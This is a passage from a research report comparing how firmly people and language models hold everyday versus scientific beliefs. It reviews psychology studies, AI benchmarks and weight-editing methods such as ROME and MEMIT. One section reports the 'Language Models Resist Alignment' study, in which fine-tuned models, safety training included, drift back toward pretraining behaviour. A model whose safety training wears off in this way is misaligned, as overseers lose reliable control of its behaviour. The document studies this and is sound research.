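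The 703 adults did this, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. The toddlers looked ahead to the true hiding place in both cases, and more often when the seeker was ignorant. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) suggests that toddlers may not yet distinguish knowledge from ignorance, or that differences in timing and the difficulty of the films may have hidden their ability to do so. The toddlers did anticipate where a character would go to reach a goal. The results therefore weaken the claim that infants already track beliefs, but not the claim that young children have expectations about goals.

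McMillan and colleagues report that another ManyBabies project, in 37 laboratories, did not find the expected preference among infants for helpful characters over unhelpful ones. Woo's experiment depends on a similar preference, although it used older children and a different procedure. Nearly all adults accept that solid things block one another and that people act on false beliefs, but only the first belief has strong evidence of an origin in infancy. There are therefore better developmental grounds for including the first in a test of everyday beliefs in language models.

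Psychologists also disagree about where early knowledge comes from. Jean Piaget's constructivist theory holds that children build their understanding of the world in stages. According to IBE-UNESCO's *Cognitive development*, critics say this theory underestimates what four-month-olds already understand. Alison Gopnik defends a different kind of constructivism, in which even infants have theories and revise them much as scientists do. Carey and Spelke respond in *Science and Core Knowledge* that the core systems resemble theories in some ways but not in others. In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that calling core knowledge a product of evolution doesn't explain how it develops in each infant.

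The two sides of this dispute make different predictions about adults. If a toddler's understanding of the world is a first theory, a better theory could replace it. If it comes from a core system that stays active throughout life, as Spelke holds, later learning can only add to it.

### What science lessons do to everyday beliefs

Everyday beliefs can be false. Spelke and Kinzler note that the core principles hold at the scale at which people and animals act, but at the smallest scales science can probe, objects are neither cohesive nor continuous. Some everyday beliefs are wrong even at human scale. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Michael McCloskey asked college students where a ball would land if someone dropped it while running. The ball keeps the runner's forward speed as it falls, so it lands ahead of the point where the runner let go. About half the students thought it would fall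 straight down.

McCloskey's 1983 explanation was that people hold a naive theory of motion. They think a moving object carries an internal force, or impetus, which someone or something gave it and which gradually runs out. In this view, a ball that is merely dropped has received no push, so it should fall straight down. This contradicts Newton's theory, in which an object needs no force to keep moving. Belief in impetus meets this report's definition of an everyday belief because it is about ordinary objects and people acquire it without being taught.

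Physics courses teach the Newtonian answer, and the question is what happens to the old one. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested this for ten fields, from fractions to evolution. They wrote statements in sets of four, so that intuition and science agreed on two and conflicted on the other two:

| | Scientifically true | Scientifically false |
|---|---|---|
| **Intuitively true** | Rocks are composed of matter | Fire is composed of matter |
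| **Intuitively false** | Air is composed of matter | Numbers are composed of matter |

In the main study, published in 2012, 150 college students judged 200 such statements as quickly as they could. Rhea Borja reports in *Science Fact or Fiction* that the students were slower and less accurate in all ten fields when intuition and science conflicted. *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) reports that the conflict appeared for 86% of the 50 concepts tested.

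*Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) gives more detail for an earlier group of 65 students. Averaged over the ten fields, these students judged about 84% of the statements correctly when intuition and science agreed and about 63% when they conflicted. Conflict also slowed the students down, by between a tenth of a second for inheritance and six-tenths for fractions. In most fields, the delay remained even when only correct answers were counted. This is the most telling result, because a student who correctly says that coral is alive has evidently learned the biology but still hesitates.

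The results for mechanics and evolution are less informative because students got only about half of the conflicting statements right in those fields, which is what guessing would produce. Many of them had probably never mastered the scientific theory, so their errors are weak evidence about whether learning a theory replaces an intuition.

Greater experience does not seem to remove the conflict. Shtulman and Harrington gave the same task to 104 students and 48 older adults, whose average age was 65. The older adults were just as accurate, but the conflicting statements delayed them more. The delay also appeared among the ten science professors in the group. That is a small sample, and Shtulman and Young (2024) point out in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* that a professor's expertise covers only some of the ten fields.

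Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston had found something similar in 2013 with a larger group of physical scientists from leading American universities. They asked the scientists to judge explanations of natural events, either quickly or with no time limit. Some explanations wrongly gave nature a purpose, such as the claim that the earth has an ozone layer to protect it from ultraviolet light. Under time pressure, the scientists accepted more of these explanations but stayed accurate on control statements, so they were not just making more mistakes in general. Overall, they accepted fewer than students did, but no fewer than humanities scholars. Long education seems to reduce the habit of seeing purposes in nature, with no further reduction from a scientific career. Shtulman and Young's caveat applies here too, since a physicist who works on string theory may rarely think about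 ozone.

Shtulman and Young therefore tried to reduce the conflict. They gave 138 students a tutorial that explained the science of either life or matter and refuted common misconceptions. Afterwards the students judged counterintuitive statements more accurately, but no faster. In a separate experiment with 100 students, showing scientific diagrams between the statements also improved accuracy but not speed, compared with showing everyday photographs. If the lessons had erased the intuitions, the students should also have become faster. Shtulman and Young conclude that teaching helps students choose the scientific answer over the intuitive one, but that the two still conflict.

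Studies of Alzheimer's disease and brain imaging both support this account. Even without time pressure, adults with Alzheimer's, which weakens the ability to hold back an unwanted response, often judge that the sun and the wind are alive and that flowers and trees are not, as young children do. People who correctly reject the idea that heavier balls fall faster show increased activity in brain areas associated with detecting errors and inhibiting responses when they watch balls fall.

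Psychologists call this suppression without replacement. Shtulman and Harrington write that intuition "can be overridden but not overwritten". Instruction gives a person a second answer and the ability to suppress the first. The first answer returns when haste, distraction or disease causes that ability to fail.

### Why persistence does not yet establish a separate layer

The suppression account persuasively describes what science students go through, but it is weaker support for the strata hypothesis, partly because the intuitive and scientific answers also differ in other ways. People have heard and thought "rocks are composed of matter" more often than "air is composed of matter", and are probably surer of it. Shtulman and Valcarcel matched their statements for length and grammar, but not for familiarity or confidence. They asked students how certain they were of each answer, mainly to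 give them a rest between statements, and left these ratings out of their 2011 analysis. One would need those ratings to separate entrenchment from prior probability.

People also learned the intuitive answer before the scientific one. A belief that someone forms at three and uses for ten years before a teacher contradicts it may persist because it was learned early, whatever its subject. One could test this by teaching people a false theory about something unfamiliar, letting them use it for years and then correcting it. If the false theory still slowed them down, early learning would explain the persistence equally well as the everyday content of the beliefs. Language models offer another test because they don't learn everyday beliefs years before scientific ones.

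Shtulman and Valcarcel also found that conflict reduced accuracy somewhat more in fields where people usually change their theories in adolescence or later (23 percentage points) than in fields where they do so in childhood (19 points). They suggest that people may have understood or absorbed the later theories less well. This looks more like a gradual effect of learning than a boundary between two layers.

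Not all of the persistent intuitions are part of the shared everyday picture. The idea that heat is a substance, for instance, concerns something hidden and looks rather like an informal theory. Psychologists have measured the persistence of everyday beliefs that science contradicts, but they have little direct evidence about those it doesn't contradict, such as the belief that dropped cups fall. Most people would expect these beliefs to be the firmest.

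### Political, religious and conspiracy beliefs

People's political commitments are often hard to change, although the other half of the strata hypothesis is that theoretical and ideological beliefs change more easily than commonsense ones. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero.

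Factual beliefs about politics, however, are easier to change than votes. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood (*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, 2020) showed people corrections of false statements by Donald Trump. The corrections made his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate but did not lower their opinion of him.

Most American adults still identify with the religion of their childhood, but 35% do not, the Pew Research Center reported in 2025. Losing a religion can take decades, and religious identity is only a rough guide to belief. Studies of believers also suggest that doctrine may add to everyday thinking without replacing it. People who accept that God differs from any human being still seem to use their ordinary expectations about persons when they reason about God.

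*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether argument can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, a hard test because these beliefs have a reputation for being immune to argument. The study recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, and each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. Some then had a three-round conversation with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against that evidence, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with it. The argument reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell.

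Later work by overlapping teams reproduced the effect. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that it was about as large when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also found that it depended on the model being able to offer facts and evidence. Participants were therefore responding to reasons, not merely deferring to a machine. Still, after a fall of a fifth, the average participant held the belief less strongly but had not given it up.

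The research on conspiracy beliefs and the research on intuitions about motion measure different things, so we cannot conclude from them that conspiracy beliefs change after a short conversation while intuitions about motion survive a physics degree. Costello and colleagues asked people for considered ratings. By that measure, everyday beliefs also change, since most adults who learn that the Earth orbits the sun will say so for the rest of their lives. Shtulman and Valcarcel used response speed to look for traces of earlier beliefs in people who answered correctly. A fair comparison would require timing former conspiracy believers as they judged statements about their old theory. If they hesitated too, lingering traces would not be unique to everyday beliefs.

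### Signs of entrenchment to look for in a model

Research on people suggests three ways to measure how firmly a language model holds a belief. One is the amount of intervention needed to install a new answer, which for people might be measured in minutes of conversation or years of lessons. For a model, researchers can choose one method and count the training steps, documents or turns of argument needed for the new answer to reach a set probability.

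Another test is whether the old answer returns under pressure. An experimenter could forbid the model to write out its reasoning, ask the question in an unfamiliar style, press it to reconsider, or train it further on unrelated text. These methods would replace time pressure, which has no exact equivalent because a typical model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token however urgent the question is. The experimenter can also directly measure the probability that the model still gives the old answer, whereas psychologists have to infer competition between old and new answers in people from a delay of a few tenths of a second. The old answer's return would not by itself prove that the belief is entrenched, because a careless edit can wear off whatever belief it changed. The experimenter would therefore need to change theoretical beliefs in the same way as a control.

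The last measurement is how far a change spreads to related judgments. Trump's supporters accepted corrections without changing their opinion of him, and a physics student can recite Newton's first law and still expect a ball dropped by a runner to fall straight down. A model that now answers that released cups hang in the air might still generate stories in which plates smash on the floor. An experimenter would match the statements for centrality and then count the share of related answers that changed. The matching is needed because a belief with more connections has more related judgments that a change may not affect.

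## Tests of everyday physical and psychological knowledge in models

Researchers can't test how firmly a model holds an everyday belief unless it has that belief. Before comparing how well everyday and theoretical beliefs resist change, they need to check that the model holds both kinds and applies them in situations it has not met before.

Researchers have tested this everyday knowledge with text and with pictures. Text tests measure beliefs better, because a model can believe that hidden objects still exist but misread a picture and answer a question about it incorrectly.

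### Physical and social knowledge in text

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, built a test of 4,374 short items in eleven areas, including social relations, materials and space. Each item has two contexts and two conclusions, and each conclusion fits only one of the contexts. In one example, a person either drops or lifts an object, which then moves either toward the ground or away from it. A model passes the first half of this item if

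P(toward the ground | dropped) > P(toward the ground | lifted)

and passes the second half if "away from the ground" is more probable after "lifted" than after "dropped". Each half earns half a mark, so guessing scores 50% on average.

With this design, a model can't pass just by favoring the more common phrase. Writers may mention falling more often than rising, but that would make "toward the ground" more probable after both contexts, and a model has to connect dropping with falling to pass.

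Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 openly available models. The best scored 80%, while people scored 95%. The models did best on social interactions, such as whether someone who is being rude is insulting the other person, averaging 86%. They did worst on spatial relations, such as what is on Ali's left after Ali turns round. There they averaged 62%, while people averaged 96%. Replacing the names and objects in the items changed some models' scores by as much as seven points, though the right answers stayed the same.

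The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, and all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026. The scores are more relevant to research on weight editing, which often uses open models like these because it requires access to the weights. A spatial belief in such a model might be easy to change simply because the model barely held it. Ivanova and colleagues also noted that editing research had mostly dealt with encyclopaedic facts, and suggested using their test items to look for the parts of a model responsible for basic physical and social concepts.

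### The CoreCognition benchmark

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 models that accept images as well as text. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions on twelve abilities, which they arranged by Piaget's stages of development. The list extends Spelke's core knowledge to include abilities that children develop late. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for two OpenAI models released in 2024.

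| Ability | What it involves | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Seeing where one object ends and another begins | 85.7 | 87.2 | 78.8 |
| Continuity | Objects persist as cohesive wholes | 78.9 | 63.4 | 64.0 |
| Permanence | Objects still exist when out of sight | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 |
| Spatiality | Basic geometry of space | 75.6 | 68.0 | 61.2 |
| Perceptual constancy | A change in appearance need not be a physical change | 90.7 | 81.2 | 87.8 |
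| Intuitive physics | How things interact | 91.5 | 58.8 | 75.5 |
| Perspective taking | What others see | 92.0 | 43.1 | 55.2 |
| Conservation | Quantities survive a change of shape or layout | 88.9 | 70.0 | 78.4 |
| Hierarchy | Which categories include which | 71.9 | 57.5 | 75.5 |
| Intentionality | What others want | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| Mechanical reasoning | How the state of a device relates to actions on it | 87.7 | 77.5 | 85.1 |
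| Tool use | Using objects to reach a goal | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 |

Developers have since replaced both models, so these scores are out of date. The models matched or beat people at using tools and recognising intentions but fell far behind on object permanence and perspective taking, which children master earlier. Larger models were better at most of the abilities that children develop late, but little better at most of the early ones and worse at perspective taking.

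Li and colleagues concluded that the models lacked core knowledge. They altered 45 questions to reverse the right answer, to check whether the models' correct answers came from understanding. Many models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions, which suggests that they recognised a familiar type of picture without working out what it showed.

However, Li and colleagues also found that putting a short description of the relevant concept before each question raised accuracy by more than six percentage points, while most other changes to the prompt did not help. They suggest that the description helps a model retrieve knowledge it already has. If so, some of the failures occurred because models did not use knowledge they had.

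Models from 2025 and 2026 still did badly on some of these skills. In *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored 67 out of 100 on basic visual tasks on which young children scored 95. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The models did relatively well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics, but were close to chance at mental rotation, which means recognising a shape after it has been turned. In *WorldBench* (2026), the Gemini and Qwen models had more trouble with scenes involving object permanence than with any other kind.

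### Failures of vision and failures of knowledge

Infants in looking-time experiments show that they expect a hidden box to still be there. A typical CoreCognition question on object permanence also requires tracking the hidden object's location. Someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles the cups, and the model has to identify the cup with the ball. A model could get this wrong by losing track of the cup, even if it encodes that the ball still exists.

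Perspective taking raises the same problem. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) showed models a card and asked what a monkey facing it from the other side would see, which in effect meant turning the image upside down. 91% of models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers, and about three-quarters of their errors described the card as it looked from the camera's position. Separate questions tested whether a model recognised that the monkey's view differed and whether it could rotate the image. Most models did worse on the full task than their scores on these parts predicted. They seem to have had trouble combining the steps, so their errors are weak evidence that they believe everyone sees the same thing.

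Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, tried to directly separate what models see from what they know. They showed 112 models frames from videos in which, for example, someone pours water into a glass of a different shape or spreads out a row of coins. The quantity stayed the same in half of the videos and changed in the other half. People answered 98% of the questions correctly. Only three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got both videos in a matched pair right more than a third of the time.

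Luo and colleagues then replaced the frames with blank white images. When the quantity had stayed the same, the models answered about 86% of questions correctly, compared with about 60% with the original frames. The models tended to answer "the same" by default, and real images weakened this tendency without helping them identify what had happened. Luo and colleagues take this to mean that the models' main problem is extracting information from images, not missing knowledge.

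The result fits that explanation but doesn't show that the models know quantities are conserved. The questions ask whether two amounts are the same and never mention pouring, and the option for no change begins with "Yes", so a habit of agreeing would produce the same answers. In a test of 12 models, written descriptions of the videos didn't solve the problem either. They made the models lean towards "changed" for volume and size, whether or not the quantity had changed.

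Luo and colleagues examined the internal workings of only one model. Its wrong answers of "the same" were more confident than its correct answers that the amount had changed. This looks a little like entrenchment, as if a default answer outweighed the evidence. But when the model made this error, its attention was also more on the first frame and less on the later ones, so it may have barely processed the evidence.

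*Pixels to Principles* (2025) supports the idea that models lose information between processing an image and answering a question about it. None of the models tested, including Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, exceeded 54% accuracy when asked whether scenes were physically possible. The part of the model that converts images into numbers separated possible scenes from impossible ones, but the part that produces language did not use this distinction.

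### Training on block towers

If a model lacks intuitive physics, training might supply it. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on images of towers of coloured blocks. Some copies of the model learned to judge whether a tower was stable, and others learned how far to move a misplaced block. Some copies learned by trial and error, with rewards for good moves, and others learned from examples of correct answers.

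With both methods, the copies learned their trained task almost perfectly. Those that judged stability, for example, reached 94% and 97% accuracy. But the skill seldom carried over to other tasks. Copies that had learned to centre a block on top of a tower earned nearly all of the 20 available points, but scored below zero when the misplaced block lay on the floor beside the tower. Copies trained on stability were right about 60% of the time on photographs of real wooden towers, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but worse than people did.

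A simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity could tell stable towers from unstable ones even before training. The readout may have detected only the position of the blocks, because a few pixels along the centre line of these images reveal whether a tower is stable. Its success therefore doesn't establish that the model had knowledge of physics it didn't use. There was some sign of shared learning in an older model, which learned to judge stability faster if it had first learned to move blocks.

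These experiments tried to add physical knowledge, whereas the strata hypothesis is about resistance to losing it, but they are still relevant to measuring changes in belief. If training can perfect a model's performance on one task about blocks without affecting its performance on a nearly identical one, it might also lead a model to output the claim that unsupported blocks stay up without changing its predictions about unsupported cups.

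### Reasoning about other people's beliefs

The test in which Sally looks for her marble in the wrong place is easy to present as text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kosinski tested GPT-4 on forty newly written stories of this kind and found that it solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman had already shown that such success could be fragile. In one familiar story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. If the bag is transparent, the person can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5, an older model, often failed to take this into account.

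Small open models are still unreliable at predicting where a character will look for an object that has been moved. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 of these models 192 passages in which one character moves an object, either in front of a second character or while that character is away. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the second character looking in the old and new locations. Only 14 models responded reliably to what the second character knew. The best model got 74.5% of the passages right, compared with about 83% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

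Models trained to reason step by step do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini all answered the standard test perfectly and got most of a new set of altered stories right. Nearly all of them still failed on two kinds of alteration. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The intended answer seems to depend on picturing the room, where Adu would see at a glance that the flower had moved.

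Claude made a more revealing mistake with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". When asked what Jake believes is in the box, Claude answered shoes. When asked why, it corrected itself and said Jake knew about the toys because he had just put them there. Claude could work out what Jake believed, but its first answer followed the pattern of a well-known puzzle. An experimenter who asked only once could conclude that Claude lacked an everyday belief, and one who asked the follow-up could mistake the correction for successful persuasion.

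In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internal components of language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as they solved theory-of-mind stories. One group of components tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. The first group also helped with outdated photographs, so it was not specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model has other components specific to beliefs.

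This result suggests that everyday beliefs about minds may not have a separate part of the model to themselves. An edit meant to stop the model expecting people to act on false beliefs might also damage its reasoning about old photographs. That would make the belief more central, and perhaps harder to change cleanly, for reasons unrelated to its being an everyday belief.

### How everyday facts reach a model through text

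People seldom write down what everyone knows. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces this to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that speakers should give as much information as their listeners need and no more. As a result, text over-represents the unusual, which is called reporting bias. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), this bias makes it harder for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

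Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) note in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that "green banana" is much more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, because a writer has little reason to mention that a banana is yellow. When they asked the early language model RoBERTa what colour most bananas are, its top answer was green.

They then tested larger models on the typical colours of 521 objects. For objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots, choosing the colour that most often appeared next to the object's name in books gave the right answer 44% of the time. Small models did no better. The largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM exceeded 80% when given five examples first. As models grew very large, their answers also came to match people's judgments more closely than they matched how often each colour appeared next to the object's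 name. Large models can therefore learn some everyday facts that text seldom states.

Language models can learn everyday physical facts that text rarely states, because writers constantly take them for granted. "She caught the cup before it hit the floor" does not state that cups fall, but it would make little sense if they didn't. The same is true of sentences about shelves, spills, ladders and safety nets. A model that has learned how things fall will predict the next word better in all of them, so pretraining rewards that knowledge.

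Text rarely states everyday facts, such as that dropped cups fall, but much of it relies on them. If the strength of a belief depends on how often text states it, everyday beliefs should be weak, and a modest number of documents about floating cups could outnumber the sentences that say cups fall. If it depends on how much text relies on the belief, everyday beliefs should be very strong. Both could be true of different behaviour, so that a model's direct answers about cups change easily while cups still fall in its stories. The inverse-square law could show the opposite pattern, since textbooks state it repeatedly but few ordinary stories depend on it.

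Li and colleagues speculate that core knowledge is spread widely across a model's parameters because it recurs in so many contexts, while knowledge of something like a historical event may be concentrated in one place. If they are right, an everyday belief should be harder to change with a small local edit than an isolated fact. They did not test this, though, and a theory used in many fields might be spread just as widely.

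### Repetition, order and drift back to pretraining

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the more often a fact appeared in the training text, the more likely the model was to recall it. This pattern emerged early in training. Research summarised in *FictionalQA* (2025) shows that larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a text.

The model in *LMEnt* (2025) continued to gain and lose facts throughout pretraining, and how often a fact appeared only partly explained whether the model kept it. Timing may also matter. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that a model may lose rare facts that appear only early in training because later text overwrites them. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that forgetting follows a power law, fast at first and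 then slower. A fact is more likely to last if it comes up again before the model has forgotten it. Writers take everyday facts for granted so often that these facts are never absent from the training text for long, and the same must be true of the best-known scientific theories.

Whether a model retains a fact also depends on how it is taught later ones. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others. The model retained the first fact in only about 8% of cases when they taught the later facts by repeating the same statement, but in about 46% when they used varied examples. Even after a model stopped answering questions about the first fact, it sometimes still gave the original statement a raised probability. A belief that seems lost by one measure can therefore still show up on another, as with the science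 students' old intuitions.

All of these studies measure whether a model retains a fact after training on unrelated text. They don't test entrenchment, which is whether a belief persists when contradicted. A model might retain a fact through a trillion words of unrelated text but lose it after training on a few documents that deny it.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, come closer to that test. They argue that models are elastic, because fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their theory compares the bodies of text a model has learned from to springs joined end to end, with the larger ones stiffer. When further training disturbs the model, the following product is roughly the same for each body of text *i*:

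|*D*ᵢ| × Δ*D*ᴋʟ

Here |*D*ᵢ| is the amount of text and Δ*D*ᴋʟ is the change in how far the model's predictions are from that text. If the pretraining text is a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning text, the model's fit to the pretraining text should change a thousandth as much as its fit to the fine-tuning text.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on the output of later ones, and later versions on the output of earlier ones. Training back towards the starting point gave a lower error in every comparison, though in one case the difference was tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). Lower error doesn't necessarily mean the change was easier, because the earlier versions may have produced more predictable text.

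In another experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models given the most positive training lost its effects fastest at first, and the decline then levelled off. This rebound was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining. The second round of training pushed the models in the opposite direction, so the rebound was not spontaneous drift.

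Ji and colleagues studied tone and safety, not factual beliefs. If their account also holds for beliefs, a model trained to say that cups float should quickly return to its old answer, because so much pretraining text depends on cups falling. But their account is based only on the amount of text, not its subject, so a theoretical belief with equal support in pretraining should return just as fast. By the same account, a political view instilled by a small amount of fine-tuning should be easier to remove than one absorbed from pretraining.

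## Experiments that edit single facts in a model's weights

Weight editing is meant to change one statement and leave everything else alone. It seems well suited to testing the strata hypothesis, since an experimenter could apply the same method to an everyday belief and a theoretical one and compare the results. But most editing experiments use particular facts, such as which city a tower is in or which sport an athlete plays, rather than either kind of belief.

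### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which many later studies extend or use for comparison. ROME represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is location and the object is Seattle. An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object.

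The researchers first looked for where a model recalls such facts. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the information at each token separately. The researchers ran the model normally, then ran it with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually stopped it from giving the right answer. They then kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to its normal value. If restoring a state brought the answer back, that state helped to carry the fact. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the feed-forward parts of the middle layers mattered most at the last token of the subject's name.

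ROME treats one of these feed-forward parts as a store of keys and values. A key is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and a value is a list of numbers that represents what the model recalls about it. The layer's weights form a matrix *W* that turns keys into values. If *K* holds all the stored keys and *V* their values, then *WK* ≈ *V*. To insert a new fact, ROME takes three steps:

1. Find the key. The algorithm runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings and averages the layer's activity at the last token of the name. The result is *k\**.
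2. Find the value. The algorithm searches for a value *v\** that would make the model give the new answer if the layer produced it at that point. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues the words "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
3. Change the weights. The algorithm looks for a new matrix *Ŵ* that disturbs the existing pairs as little as possible but links the new key to the new value exactly:

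minimise ‖*ŴK* − *V*‖ such that *Ŵk\** = *v\**

The solution is *Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ, where *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text and Λ is proportional to the gap between the value the editor wants and the one the layer currently produces. The added matrix has rank one, so it responds to a single direction in key space. It has the most effect on inputs that resemble the Space Needle's key and little on others.

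*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits thousands of facts at once. MEMIT spreads each change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). Instead of using ROME's exact constraint, it minimises the total error over old and new facts. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% when ROME made the same edits one after another.

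### What counts as a successful edit

Researchers usually report three measures. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalisation is the same share for reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of similar subjects for which the model still gives the correct answer the higher probability. If an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball, a reworded question about Jordan tests generalisation and a question about Kobe Bryant tests specificity.

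To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements about particular people, places and things. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for efficacy, 96% for generalisation and 75% for specificity. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer matched it on efficacy but scored only 40% for specificity, because the new answer spread to subjects that should have kept their old ones. The unedited model already preferred the false answer in 22% of cases, so those edits had no firm belief to overturn.

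Efficacy is also a poor measure of entrenchment because ROME's constraint requires the new weights to produce *v\** however firm the old belief is. An entrenchment ordering, by contrast, determines which of two conflicting beliefs a person gives up. If a belief were unusually firm, this might show in how long the search for *v\** takes, how large the weight change is or how much other knowledge the change damages, but efficacy doesn't measure any of these.

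To measure the damage directly, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues trained small models on artificial networks of facts about 200 invented entities, then edited the models with ROME (*Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, 2025). More than 97% of the edits took effect in every model. In networks where a few entities had far more connections than the rest, as in real knowledge, edits to the well-connected entities did more damage. Most of the damage was to other facts about the same subject. In the largest model trained on such a network, only 17% of the other facts about an edited subject survived.

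Centrality therefore made these edits more damaging but did not make them fail. An edit to a general belief about cups or people might do a lot of damage because so many of a model's other beliefs are about them. But the same would be true of beliefs about gravity or electrons, so greater damage alone would not distinguish everyday beliefs from theoretical ones.

Some facts are also harder to edit than others. Meng and colleagues compared 27 relations and found that every editing method had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays. If a study used only one or two relations for each kind of belief, an apparent difference between everyday and theoretical beliefs could therefore be due to the relations chosen. Neither the ROME study nor the MEMIT study compared these two kinds of belief. The ROME study did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and the MEMIT study also excluded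 mathematical knowledge and reasoning about time. Horton's primary theory is largely about space, time and causes, and the inverse-square law is mathematical, so both sides of the comparison fall mostly outside what these experiments tested.

### Starting probability and the difficulty of an edit

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu asked in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* whether some new answers are harder to edit into a model than others. They measured the new answer's surprisal before the edit, which they called perplexingness, and after the edit, which they called ineffectiveness. Higher surprisal after the edit means the edit was less effective.

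The researchers used 2,000 CounterFact edits for each model and also wrote 99 chains of categories, such as British Shorthair, cat, animal. Each chain gave one specific edit and one abstract edit. In this example, the specific edit made a British Shorthair a kind of dog, and the abstract edit made a cat a kind of plant. They edited GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The table gives the correlation between perplexingness and ineffectiveness. A positive number means edits to less probable answers tended to work less well.

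| Edits | Model | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | GPT-2 Large | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| CounterFact | GPT-2 XL | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Category chains | GPT-2 Large | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Category chains | GPT-2 XL | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Category chains | GPT-J | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

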